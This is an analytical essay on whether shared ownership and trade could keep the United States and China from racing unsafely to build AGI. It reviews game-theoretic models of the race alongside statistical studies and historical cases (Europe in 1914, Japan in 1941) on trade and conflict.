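This example uses invented numbers to show how shares could change a state's decision, and when they would not. Two equally capable states compete for a commercial prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. A state that cuts safety while the other stays careful wins 70 per cent of the time, but also creates a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. It expects 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56, which is more than 50, so it cuts safety.

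Now suppose each side receives 30 per cent of the other's prize. Two careful states still expect 50 each. A state that races alone keeps 70 if it wins and receives 30 if it loses, so it expects

0.8 × (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30) = 46.4

and it stays careful. For any share *k*, racing is worth 56 − 32*k*, which equals 50 when *k* is 18.75 per cent. Sharing works here because the only benefit of racing is a better chance of being the one who wins. Shares make that benefit smaller, while the catastrophe costs as much as before.

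Shared stakes restrain the states only if they believe that the winner will pay. If each saw an even chance that the other would seize its shares, a 30 per cent holding would count as 15 per cent. Racing would then be worth 51.2, and the holdings would no longer restrain either state.

Shares also give a state less reason to be careful if it expects its rival to race. With 30 per cent shares, and if the chance of catastrophe stays at 20 per cent when both race, joining in yields 0.8 × 50 = 40, while staying careful yields 0.8 × (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30) = 33.6. Both states being careful is an equilibrium at this level, but so is both racing. Shares would have to reach 50 per cent before a state had no reason to join a race that its rival had started. Below that, each state also needs some assurance about what the other is doing.

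In the final case, the winner also gains a military advantage worth 200, which the two states cannot share. Careful states now expect 50 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 each. A state that races alone expects 46.4 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 200 = 158.4, so the incentive to race returns. Larger shares would not remove it, because even if the states split the commercial prize equally, racing alone would yield 152, which is still more than 150.

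Fear of the catastrophe could still restrain them. The example has so far counted a catastrophe only as the loss of the prizes. With 30 per cent shares, a state would stay careful if it expected a catastrophe to make it lose at least 42 on top of the prizes. Without shares, it would have to expect to lose at least 90 on top of them. Shares therefore still help, but only if a state already fears the technology.

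In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds a similar pattern in a set of games between the United States and China. Cooperation gives both countries the fastest growth, yet in the simplest game each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. The conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that build up for both sides, such as AI misuse or loss of control.

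### When would rival states hold back?

The published model closest to this illustration comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the first country to build AGI a payoff *A* and the other country a payoff *B*, its gains once the technology spreads. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a chance *x* of being first, where *x* is below one half. Each country does best to accelerate, whatever the other does, if

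(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would be better off if neither did. Raising the loser's payoff *B* makes the dilemma less likely. If *x* is 0.3 and the gap between the payoffs is 100, the left-hand side is 20. If wider sharing narrows the gap to 40, the left-hand side falls to 8, and a danger that reduces payoffs by 10 is enough to end the dilemma. Both countries being careful then becomes an equilibrium, though both racing is still one as well.

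Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again between careful development and racing in each period until AGI arrives, while earning returns from ordinary AI. Careful development is easier to sustain if it brings higher returns than racing in the meantime. Existing trade could help sustain it if a partner would cut that trade in response to racing. But the returns earned before AGI count for less as AGI gets closer, so the incentive for restraint would weaken when it was most needed.

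Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two self-interested states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. A state can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its work as safe as possible. If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe, and *C* can be larger than the value of winning. The winner's advantage, *W*, depends on hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly victory turns into military power. Economic ties would enter the model by lowering *W*.

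For two equally capable states, neither gains by breaking a mutual pause if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.3) × (1 − exp(−0.15/*σ*)) − 1

where *σ* measures technological uncertainty. With *σ* at 0.1 and a winner who takes everything (*W* = 1), a catastrophe has to be about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If *W* falls to 0.7, 0.8 times is enough. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect, since racing is less tempting when it may not bring victory.

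A state that expects its rival to race will pause only at a much higher *C*, above about 8.9 when *W* is 1 or 5.9 when *W* is 0.7. When *C* is between the lower and higher thresholds, the states are in what Roussel and colleagues call a "Trust" world, where each would pause if it were sure the other would too.

A pause appeals least to the country that is behind. Suppose one state has a 73 per cent chance of winning if both pause, with *σ* still at 0.1 and *W* at 1. The leader would keep to a mutual pause if *C* were above 0.4, but the laggard would do so only if *C* were above 2.8. Lowering *W* to 0.7 for the laggard alone would reduce its threshold to about 1.7. This suggests that, with China behind, a Chinese stake in American AI would do more to sustain a pause than an American stake in Chinese AI.

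Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, citing expert warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the AI safety institutes that followed. These are signs of concern, but they don't show whether any government thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. The model also has only two players, who choose once, and the race ends when one of them succeeds.

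How much the loser's share matters also depends on what a pause means. In the moratorium model, states that pause may still build superintelligence, only more safely. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats a pause as an agreement that nobody builds it. A state tempted to break that agreement compares the status quo with a gamble between victory and doom. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 per cent chance of doom is enough to deter it. The loser's payoff is not part of this comparison, so promising the loser cheap AI services would not make the agreement more stable. Cross-ownership could still make it more stable, because it reduces what the winner keeps.

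### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating if, as a supporter of racing might claim, superintelligence would bring such military power that no country could risk coming second. If superintelligence would let its owner overcome nuclear deterrence, a rival about to lose the race would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but a project that large would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

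The same premise implies that losing control is more likely and more harmful. To gain a decisive advantage over other countries' armies and AI systems, a country's AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it. Even if the country kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power at home, which undermines the case for racing to protect democracy.

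Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. They therefore put their hopes in verification. But one of their examples shows why danger alone may not prevent a race. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, it will go ahead, because the first risk is smaller.

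A stake in the rival's success could matter here. Suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. The United States would then do better to hold back if it considered a safe Chinese victory less than about 44 per cent as bad as a loss of control. Economic ties would have to make a Chinese victory much less frightening than the argument for racing assumes, though not necessarily welcome.

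### What rivals know about each other

Economic ties also spread information, because investors ask for accounts, suppliers see orders, and engineers change employers. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is lowest when nobody knows any team's capability. When two rivals each know their own capability, learning about the other's can raise or lower the danger. They may find that one is too far behind to catch up, which lets both relax, or that they are almost level, which makes both cut corners.

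Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, Emery-Xu and colleagues' term for how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at about the point where giving up a tenth of full safety raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 65 per cent. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. Openness through trade and investment would therefore be most useful early on, and could make the final stage more dangerous.

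Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, the Americans learned that a close rival had moved ahead in space, and they sped up their own satellite programme. These cases fit the theory but do not test it, because the researchers chose them to illustrate results they had already derived.

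### From the models to real governments

All of these models treat enmity, or the loser's payoff, as a given number. They can show what would happen if enmity fell, but finding out whether trade between real countries would lower it takes statistics and experiments. Emery-Xu and colleagues trace enmity to existing rivalry and to the harm that losing would do to a state's security. The United States accepted risks in building the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get one, and they presume that it would have accepted fewer if the competitor had been Britain. Trade might gradually soften a rivalry, but it is harder to see how it would make a rival's decisive weapon less dangerous.

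The models also put profit and security on one scale. The worked illustration adds 100 of commercial gain to 200 of military advantage, which assumes that a government would trade one for the other at a fixed rate. Alekseev and Lin's estimate of what the United States would pay for victory over China also assumes such a rate. Katzke and Futerman instead assume that states put survival first. No dividend could compensate such a state for being at a rival's mercy, and shared profits would matter only if they changed its view of what the rival would do after winning.

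The people who receive the profits may not be the ones who decide whether to race. If pension funds and private investors in China held 30 per cent of an American AI company, they would collect the dividends, while the Chinese government would face the military consequences of losing. The government's own stake in an American success could be far below 30 per cent, and in the illustration it would still race if that stake were under 18.75 per cent.

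## What statistics and experiments show about trade and hostility

Researchers have compared thousands of pairs of countries over several decades to test whether trade makes them less hostile, and a few have run experiments on voters. The best recent work suggests that trade reduces armed conflict on average. The effect looks much weaker when either government is authoritarian, and it may fade when trade builds up the weaker side's military power. Both conditions could apply to trade in AI chips between the United States and China.

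### Why simple comparisons mislead

Neighbouring countries trade more than distant ones, but they also fight more, because they have borders to dispute. Allies trade more and fight less. A simple comparison of trade and conflict therefore can't separate the effect of trade from the effects of proximity and alliances.

Hostility also reduces trade. War does so severely, but *Rivalries, War, and Trade* (Garfinkel, Linask and Zylkin, 2025) shows that countries can lose a good deal of trade without fighting. The study combined trade figures for 195 countries from 1950 to 2019 with a list of strategic rivalries, meaning pairs of governments that each see the other as a competitive and threatening enemy. The political scientist William Thompson and colleagues compiled the list from historical records and official statements, so a pair can appear on it without having fought, and 61 per cent of the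 pairs that were rivals at some point did not fight each other in those seventy years.

Rivalry cut trade between two countries by about 17 per cent, apart from any effect of war. Trade fell by about 29 per cent when they quarrelled over two kinds of issue, such as territory and ideology, and by 64 per cent when they quarrelled over three. Trade was also lower than usual in the ten years before a war. If countries that trade little are more likely to fight, part of the reason may be that companies and governments expected conflict and found other trading partners.

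The estimated fall for semiconductors and the machines that make them was about 44 per cent, though this figure is imprecise. Garfinkel and colleagues think government policy may explain much of the fall, because armies also need chips.

Countries that regard each other as threats do not always trade less. The negative effect of rivalry on trade faded after the Cold War, and between 2001 and 2019 rivalry was associated with about 17 per cent more trade, although the evidence for an increase is statistically weak. Thompson and colleagues date the current rivalry between the United States and China from 1996, and trade between the two countries boomed afterwards. They class the rivalry as a contest over influence and prestige, a type that reduces trade less than rivalries over territory or ideology do.

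### The older dispute

Political scientists argued for years about trade and peace while measuring different things. John Oneal and Bruce Russett, in *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), studied the years 1950 to 1985 and found that countries with closer trade ties had fewer armed disputes. They divided the trade between two countries by each one's GDP and used the lower figure, reasoning that the less dependent country has less to lose and is freer to start a fight. Katherine Barbieri, in *Economic Interdependence* (1996), measured each partner's share of a country's total trade. She found nearly the opposite for 1870 to 1938, with the most closely tied pairs more likely to come into conflict.

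These measures can differ widely for the same pair of countries. If a country's foreign trade is worth a tenth of its GDP and half of that trade is with one neighbour, its dependence on that neighbour is 50 per cent on Barbieri's measure and 5 per cent on Oneal and Russett's. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke shifted the focus from trade to finance, and argued that open capital markets, economic development and similar foreign-policy interests explain the peace that others had credited to democracy.

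None of this settled whether trade prevents conflict or conflict prevents trade. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated both effects together in *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004) and found that conflict reduced trade, but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett argued in reply, in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010), that trade does reduce conflict once the analysis of conflict accounts for countries' size and the distance between them.

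In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig used two measures chosen to affect trade without directly affecting conflict. These were the tariff preferences that rich countries grant to poor ones and how remote two countries are from other suppliers. They concluded that trade between two countries makes conflict between them less likely, while trade with everyone else makes it more likely. In *Trade and War, Revisited* (2025), Ito checked their code and found that the variable for tariff preferences contained values such as 5 and 8, when only 0, 1 and 2 were possible. After Ito corrected it, neither tariff preferences nor remoteness gave usable results in data for 1976 to 2014.

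### Cheaper air freight as a test

In *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use variation in trade that came from changes in aviation between 1962 and 2014. Over that period, long-range jets and dedicated cargo planes made it much cheaper to fly goods. Countries that are close together by air but far apart by sea gained the most.

Christopher Meissner, one of the researchers, and Philip Luck give two examples in *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq has to travel 14,000 kilometres through the Suez Canal, while the direct air route is less than 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so air freight changed little for them. Nobody chose these routes for political reasons.

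Feng and colleagues can therefore compare how trade grew in the two kinds of pair, and how often the countries in each came into conflict. If trade doubled in pairs like Lithuania and Iraq relative to pairs like Germany and Norway, and conflict became 30 per cent less likely, they would attribute the whole reduction to trade.

They find that doubling trade reduces the risk of armed conflict by roughly thirty per cent, and that the conflicts that did occur were less intense. In a separate test, they find that more trade makes two governments less likely to become strategic rivals. This result matters more for AI than the figure for armed conflict because it concerns how governments see each other before any fighting starts. That is the closest of these measures to the enmity in models of an AI race.

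Armed disputes are rare, so a 30 per cent reduction is small in absolute terms. In Ito's data, a country had a dispute with any given partner in about 0.44 per cent of years, and a 30 per cent cut would lower that to about 0.31 per cent. The usual dataset also counts threats, shows of force and military alerts as disputes, and only about 8 per cent of Ito's cases reached the level of war, defined as at least 1,000 military deaths.

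The largest reductions were in East and Southeast Asia, where China, South Korea, Thailand, Myanmar and the Philippines benefited most. The political scientist Benjamin Goldsmith has another explanation for the region's lack of major wars since 1979. He attributes it to China's change of economic model in 1978. The volume of trade rose sharply afterward, but the region's economies were also growing quickly, so trade did not become much more important relative to their size. If he is right, trade could double without making countries much more dependent on one another, and governments' decision to put growth first might explain more of the peace. Feng and colleagues' method should remove some of the influence of China's policy change, because that change did not alter the distance by sea between any two ports.

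### Could air links bring peace without trade?

Their calculation works only if cheaper flights affect conflict solely through trade. Economists call this condition the exclusion restriction, and MIT OpenCourseWare (2025) teaches it with an earlier study that used air and sea routes to estimate trade's effect on national income. But aeroplanes also carry tourists, students, engineers and diplomats, who might make war less likely even without trade. If personal contact accounted for 10 of the 30 percentage points, trade would account for only 20.

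Feng and colleagues' second test makes the problem clearer. In 1985 the Soviet Union began to let foreign airlines fly non-stop across its territory between Europe and East Asia, which cut the typical flight from London to Tokyo from 18 hours to less than 12. Trade between the affected countries rose sharply, and Luck and Meissner report that the test confirms the main result.

Söderlund (2019), in *The Importance of Business Travel for Trade*, examined why trade grew after the same event. Trade grew even in goods that rarely travel by air, so cheaper freight cannot be the whole explanation. The increase was larger for products that differ from one maker to another, which buyers and sellers have more reason to discuss in person. Söderlund concluded that the shorter flights raised trade by making it easier for business people to meet. This is good evidence that air links increase trade, but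 it also means personal contact increased along with trade.

The timing is a further difficulty. Soviet leaders wanted the foreign currency that airlines would pay, but they were also turning towards the West as the Cold War ended, which improved relations between many countries in those years. Some of the pairs that gained most, such as Britain and Japan, were also very unlikely to fight however much they traded. Both tests rely on air routes, so any direct effect of air travel on peace would bias them in the same direction.

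A change in sea routes would give a cleaner test. In *Distance, Trade, and Income*, Feyrer (2021) studied the closure of the Suez Canal from 1967 to 1975, which lengthened sea voyages but not flights. Feyrer could therefore attribute the effect on national incomes to trade in goods rather than to tourism, foreign investment or the spread of technology. Researchers could use the closure to study conflict too, but they would have to exclude Egypt, Israel and the other countries involved in the war that shut the canal.

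Wesseler (2024), in *The Ties that Bind*, applies the air-and-sea method to a milder outcome, how similarly two countries vote at the United Nations. Wesseler measures a country's dependence on a partner by how far its real wages would initially fall if it lost trade with that partner. This measure can differ a lot from the partner's share of imports. In 2007 China supplied about 10 per cent of Thailand's imports and 8 per cent of Brazil's, but losing that trade would have cut real wages by more than 5 per cent in Thailand and only 1.2 per cent in Brazil.

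A large rise in dependence (one standard deviation) brought two countries' voting closer by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Without the air-and-sea method, the estimate was about a fifth as large. Wesseler attributes the difference to foreign policy responding more to lasting changes in trade than to yearly ups and downs. But the estimate would also grow if flights brought governments closer in ways unrelated to trade in goods. Using a simpler index of voting similarity reverses the result.

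Together, these studies make it likely that trade reduces conflict on average, but 30 per cent is probably an upper estimate for the effect of trade in goods alone. If personal contact explains part of the effect, limits on visas and scientific exchange could make countries more hostile even without reducing trade.

### When one government is authoritarian

Ito stopped using tariff preferences and instead compared each pair of countries with itself over time, sorting the pairs by type of government. China counts as authoritarian throughout, and Russia has counted as a hybrid between authoritarian and democratic since about 2012.

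The table shows the change in the number of disputes that Ito's estimates imply when trade doubles, per 100,000 yearly observations of how one country behaved towards another. The average across all pairs was about 440 disputes, of which about 230 involved the use of force.

| Governments | All disputes | Disputes involving force |
|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | −34 | −30 |
| Democratic and authoritarian | −8 | −9 |
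| Democratic and hybrid | −7 | −2 |
| Two authoritarian | +9 | +4 |
| Authoritarian and hybrid | +9 | +9 |
| Two hybrid | +3 | +12 |

For two democracies, doubling trade lowers the rate of disputes by about 8 per cent of the average. For a pair like the United States and China, the figure is about 2 per cent. The positive estimates are weak evidence that trade causes conflict. Ito could not distinguish the result for two authoritarian governments from zero.

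Ito's explanation is that voters and companies can punish a democratic government for fighting a valuable trading partner, while authoritarian rulers have less to fear from them. The pattern remained when Ito excluded oil and gas. Closer supply-chain links also went with fewer disputes between democracies, but this association was much weaker between authoritarian governments.

In another version, Ito gave trade more weight if a country relied on only a few partners and would struggle to replace them, which is closer to what most people mean by dependence. Trade measured this way still went with fewer disputes for democracies, but with more disputes for authoritarian countries. Authoritarian countries might resent their dependence, or they might trade most with neighbours they already quarrel with.

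Ito has no equivalent of air freight to separate cause from effect, so he tests whether trade in earlier years predicts later disputes. This helps only if companies and governments did not see the disputes coming, and some probably did, since Garfinkel and colleagues find that trade is already lower in the decade before a war. Even so, the difference between types of government is a strong reason not to apply a worldwide average to the United States and China. Feng and colleagues find a large benefit for China, but much of its trade in the period they studied was with Asian neighbours rather than with a rival superpower.

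Ito also wanted to test foreign investment, which might restrain governments more than trade does, but could not find adequate figures on investment between China or Russia and individual other countries. The evidence is therefore thinnest for foreign investment, the kind of tie that Bostrom's proposal for shared ownership of AI companies would create.

### Trade that builds military power

Between 1980 and 2010, trade between the United States and China grew more than a hundredfold. If every doubling of trade cut the risk of conflict by 30 per cent, this growth would have cut it by about nine-tenths. Zeng (2024) points out in *Microchips and sneakers* that tension between the two countries rose instead. It might have risen further without the trade, but the example shows that an average effect can be a poor guide to a particular pair of countries.

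Zeng's explanation is that a war interrupts trade only temporarily, while territory or a political settlement won in the war may last. A country that trade has made strong enough may therefore accept a few years of lost trade in return for a lasting gain. This is a case of Fearon's commitment problem.

How much trade reduces hostility depends on a country's ability to turn its gains from trade into military power, which Zeng calls the security externalities of trade. This ability makes little difference if one country is overwhelmingly stronger than the other. Between countries that are closer in strength, trade in strategic goods can favour peace as long as the weaker one has little ability to use it for military ends, but the calming effect fades as that ability grows. Trade in either of the goods in Zeng's title, sneakers and microchips, gives both sides something to lose, but microchips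 may also help the weaker side catch up. Zeng measured the security externalities from the network of trade in strategic goods, and the results support the theory.

Other studies that separate types of goods, several of which Wesseler reviews, have less consistent results. In 2006 Han Dorussen found that trade in manufactured goods generally goes with less conflict, but that the link is weaker for high technology. In 2010 Charles Goenner found that trade in electronics, energy and some metals goes with more conflict, while trade in chemicals and weapons goes with less. The finding on chemicals and weapons fits poorly with the idea that militarily useful trade is dangerous. However, countries may sell weapons mainly to their friends, in which case the friendship would explain the lower level of conflict.

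None of these studies is about AI chips in particular, and "electronics" covers televisions as well as processors. Still, their results make it unsafe to assume that selling China more AI chips would calm relations as much as selling it more food would.

### Assets, votes and relative gains

The economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo tested whether owning financial assets changes people's politics. Before Israel's 2015 election, they recruited 1,345 voters and gave a randomly chosen group Israeli or Palestinian assets worth roughly $50 to $100. They paid these participants to trade actively for up to seven weeks and sent them no political messages. The rest, the comparison group, received no assets.

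In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Shayo report that the assets made people around five percentage points more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process. Participants had also become more aware of how conflict could affect the wider economy, and less opposed to making concessions for peace. A direct financial incentive to vote a certain way did not explain the change in voting.

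Israeli and Palestinian assets had similar effects on votes. People who held Palestinian assets were more likely to connect the assets' value with peace, but they were also less interested in trading, and Israeli shares performed better during those weeks. This matters for proposals to share ownership of AI companies. If shares in one's own economy affect votes about as much as shares in the other side's, the experiment gives more support to the idea that people become more cautious when they see what conflict would cost than to the idea that they come to want the other side to succeed.

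The experiment also changed the minds of voters, not ministers or generals, who must weigh secret intelligence and military duties. A similar change of mind among Chinese investors would not put electoral pressure on China's leaders, who do not face elections. It might reach them through business lobbying or officials' own investments, but the experiment did not test either route.

Surveys show how concern about relative gains could limit such changes. Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim, in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), described trade policies to Americans and varied who would gain or lose from them. Respondents gave much more weight to Americans' gains than to foreigners'. Some saw trade as a competition between countries and preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both. Allison Carnegie and Nikhar Gaikwad, in *Public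 Opinion on Geopolitics and Trade* (2022), found that people also prefer trading with allies over adversaries. A plan to share the profits of AI with China could therefore be unpopular in the United States even if it made Americans richer.

### From armed disputes to AI

The statistics are most relevant to the risk that rivalry over AI turns into a war. Luck and Meissner conclude from Feng and colleagues' estimate that broad attempts to reduce trade will make conflict more likely on average, though they accept the case for reducing dependence on a few critical goods. The estimated increase in risk depends on how much trade is lost. If a ban on selling certain chips removed 2 per cent of the trade between two countries, the estimate would imply a rise in the risk of conflict of only about 1 per cent, while halving their total trade would raise it by more than 40 per cent.

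This wrongly treats every dollar of trade as equal, as Wesseler's comparison of Thailand and Brazil shows. It also assumes that a deliberate cut in trade has an equal and opposite effect to growth from cheaper flights, even though a government may see an embargo as a hostile act. Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can Sanctions Deter Wars?*, estimate that when Ukraine reduced its trade with Russia after 2014, it limited its own economic exposure to a war but made a full-scale war more likely. Their result comes from a model of one relationship, so it illustrates how cutting trade can raise the risk of war but doesn't show how often this happens.

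These studies are much harder to apply to the AI race itself. The finding on strategic rivalry suggests that trade can make governments less hostile, which lower enmity would require. But the list of rivalries records only whether two governments see each other as threatening enemies, not how much worse off either would feel if the other built AGI first. The United States and China have been on the list since 1996, so the relevant question is whether trade makes an existing rivalry milder, which a yes-or-no measure cannot show.

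None of the studies measures how much a laboratory spends on safety, how long it tests a model before release or how much it hides from foreign competitors. Governments and companies could respond to better relations by racing less, or they could keep racing because they fear each other's technology more than each other's intentions. A useful study would track measures such as testing times or the sharing of safety research as economic ties changed, but companies have been building advanced systems for only a few years and keep much of their work secret.

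Among outcomes with a long record, military spending is the closest to spending on AI. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2020), in *Arming in the global economy*, test whether trade with adversaries discourages arming and trade with friendly countries encourages it. They find some support in data from around the end of the Cold War, but call it only suggestive. Military spending is an imperfect stand-in for spending on AI, which could bring economic growth as well as military power.

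## Historical cases of trading partners that fought or made peace

Individual cases can show how leaders weighed trade when they had to choose between war and peace, which averages over thousands of pairs of countries cannot. Europe's great powers traded heavily before they fought in 1914. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after losing American oil. France and West Germany put their coal and steel under joint control in the early 1950s and have stayed at peace. Russia invaded Ukraine despite having sold gas to Germany for half a century.

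### Europe in 1914

In the years before the First World War, foreign trade equalled 38 per cent of national income in Germany, 52 per cent in Britain and 54 per cent in France, and much of this trade was among the three countries. Russia did 45 per cent of its trade with Germany. German investors financed iron mines in eastern France, although France wanted back the territory it had lost to Germany in 1871. The war killed more than 10 million people, and many political scientists regard it as the clearest counterexample to the idea that trade prevents war.

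Gartzke and Lupu (2012) argue in *Trading on Preconceptions* that the First World War began between two countries with weak economic ties, Austria-Hungary and Serbia. In 1906 Austria-Hungary stopped importing Serbian livestock to punish Serbia for turning to French suppliers and forming a customs union with Bulgaria. Serbia found other buyers. The dispute, known as the Pig War, sharply reduced trade between the two countries, so they had less to lose when they clashed again.

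Gartzke and Lupu also look at the crises between 1871 and 1913 that did not end in a great war. Britain and France came close to fighting over Siam in 1893 and over East Africa in 1898. France and Germany confronted each other over Morocco in 1905 and 1911. All these countries had close economic ties, and each time one side backed down. In and around the Balkans, where countries traded much less with one another, disputes led to war in the 1870s, in 1885, in 1897, and twice in 1912–13.

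The Moroccan crisis of 1911 is the most direct evidence that economic ties mattered. French lenders withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, German share prices fell, and financiers pressed their government to reduce the tension. But the historian L.C.F. Turner, whom Gartzke and Lupu cite on this episode, also points to the German navy's weakness and to the lack of interest in Morocco from Austria-Hungary and Russia.

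Gartzke and Lupu argue that alliances kept Germany and Russia from backing down in 1914. Both had so much to lose from a war that their threats were hard to believe. They made the threats more credible by committing themselves firmly to allies with less to lose, Austria-Hungary and Serbia, but then whether they fought depended on their allies' quarrels. Each also expected the other to give way, as both had done in 1912. The German foreign minister thought that the more firmly Germany supported Austria-Hungary, the quieter Russia would stay, while Russian leaders hoped that a show of strength would deter Germany. Trade may therefore have encouraged both sides to take risks, because each thought the other had too much to lose from a war.

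This explanation fits Germany and Russia poorly. They traded more with each other in 1913 than any other pair of European powers for which Gartzke and Lupu have figures, yet their decisions turned a Balkan war into a European one. The explanation also assumes that Germany was trying to make Russia back down. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders courted the war, and the political scientist Keir Lieber has more recently argued that they saw the crisis as an opportunity to start a war they wanted. If either is right, Germany was not bluffing. Gartzke and Lupu claim only that the evidence that trade failed in 1914 is poor, not that they have proved it restrained anyone.

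Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney defend the link between commerce and peace by looking at tariffs instead of the volume of trade. According to Gartzke and Lupu's summary, they found that countries with lower trade barriers were less prone to conflict between 1865 and 1914, and that Germany and Russia were raising tariffs against each other before the First World War. In a later book chapter, *The Achilles' Heel of Liberal International Relations Theory?* (2009), McDonald stresses that trade grew dramatically in this period despite extensive government restrictions, so a large volume of trade did not show that governments wanted open markets. Gartzke and Lupu object that protectionism is closely tied to the forces that push states towards war, so rising tariffs may have been a symptom of hostility and not a cause. Either way, a large volume of trade between the United States and China would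 not prove that relations were safe if both governments were restricting the goods they cared about most.

Mulligan (2026) argues in *The Fraying Bonds of Peace* that economic ties explain both why the great powers stayed at peace for four decades and why that peace ended in 1914. Fear of financial collapse and lost markets restrained them. But the same ties gave governments new ways to exert influence, such as loans, trade treaties and railway projects, and Britain and France used them best. Germany was vulnerable to financial setbacks, while Italy, Austria-Hungary and Russia could not secure vital interests by economic means. Between autumn 1911 and spring 1914, after a series of setbacks, the leaders of these four countries turned to military force, and others responded in kind.

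Many economic historians treat the outbreak of war as a shock from outside the world economy. The historian Tooze objects that this assumes economic integration did not help cause the war. Mulligan argues that integration did help cause it, by leaving some powers believing they could not get what they needed peacefully. A country that traded heavily but expected to lose the economic contest over AI might reach the same conclusion.

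### Japan in 1941

Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil, and the United States supplied at least three-quarters of those imports. Record (2009) explains in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* that Japan's war in China, which began in 1937, made it more dependent on the United States, which opposed the war. Japanese leaders wanted an empire partly to escape that dependence. The United States tightened its export restrictions in stages, starting with aviation fuel and some scrap metal in July 1940 and adding all scrap iron, steel and copper over the next six months.

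In late July 1941 Japanese troops occupied the south of French Indochina, which put them in a position to threaten the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States, so Japan now needed a licence for each purchase. Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing so that he could tighten or loosen the "noose". He had predicted that a complete cut-off would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. But officials who favoured a harder line, including Dean Acheson at the State Department, refused every Japanese application. When Roosevelt discovered in August that oil exports had stopped, he did not reverse the decision. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, and together the measures destroyed between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade.

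Acheson believed no rational Japanese leader could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. Many Japanese leaders also doubted they could win a long war, but they compared war with the consequences of waiting. In September the head of Japan's planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, warned that the country's liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July. The United States would restore trade only if Japan left its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdrew from China and Indochina. The Dutch refused to sell oil under British and American pressure. The historian Akira Iriye explains in *Japan's target* that Japan could therefore get oil from the Indies only by invading. On 1 December Japan decided on war, and six days later it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to protect its invasion of South-East Asia.

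Japan depended heavily on trade, expected to lose it, and attacked while it still had fuel, much as Copeland's theory of trade expectations predicts. Record thinks pride also played a large role. Accepting the American terms would have meant giving up Japan's empire and its status as a great power, which he thinks no Japanese leader could have done.

The embargo set a deadline for ambitions Japan already had. Morton shows in *Japan's Decision for War* that Japan's leaders resolved on 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, to advance into Indochina and Thailand even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The army had been training troops for the tropics since December 1940, and Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's staff had been planning an attack on Pearl Harbor since January. But the strength of the American reaction surprised the Japanese government and forced it to reassess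 its readiness for war. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for only a year and a half of fighting, and advised him to abandon the German alliance and seek an agreement with the United States. Two months into the embargo, the American magazine Time reported that Japan would have to act before its oil ran out or renounce its imperial ambitions.

The oil embargo on Japan is the closest historical parallel to denying a rival the chips it needs for advanced AI, but the two differ in several ways. An army uses up its oil, but chips work for years, so a country that cannot buy new ones falls further behind without its existing data centres stopping on a predictable date. Japan had very little oil of its own, whereas China can make chips, though less advanced ones. Japan could also hope to capture oilfields and work them, which would be much harder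 with Taiwan's chip factories. American chip controls leave most trade with China in place and do not require China to give up territory, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

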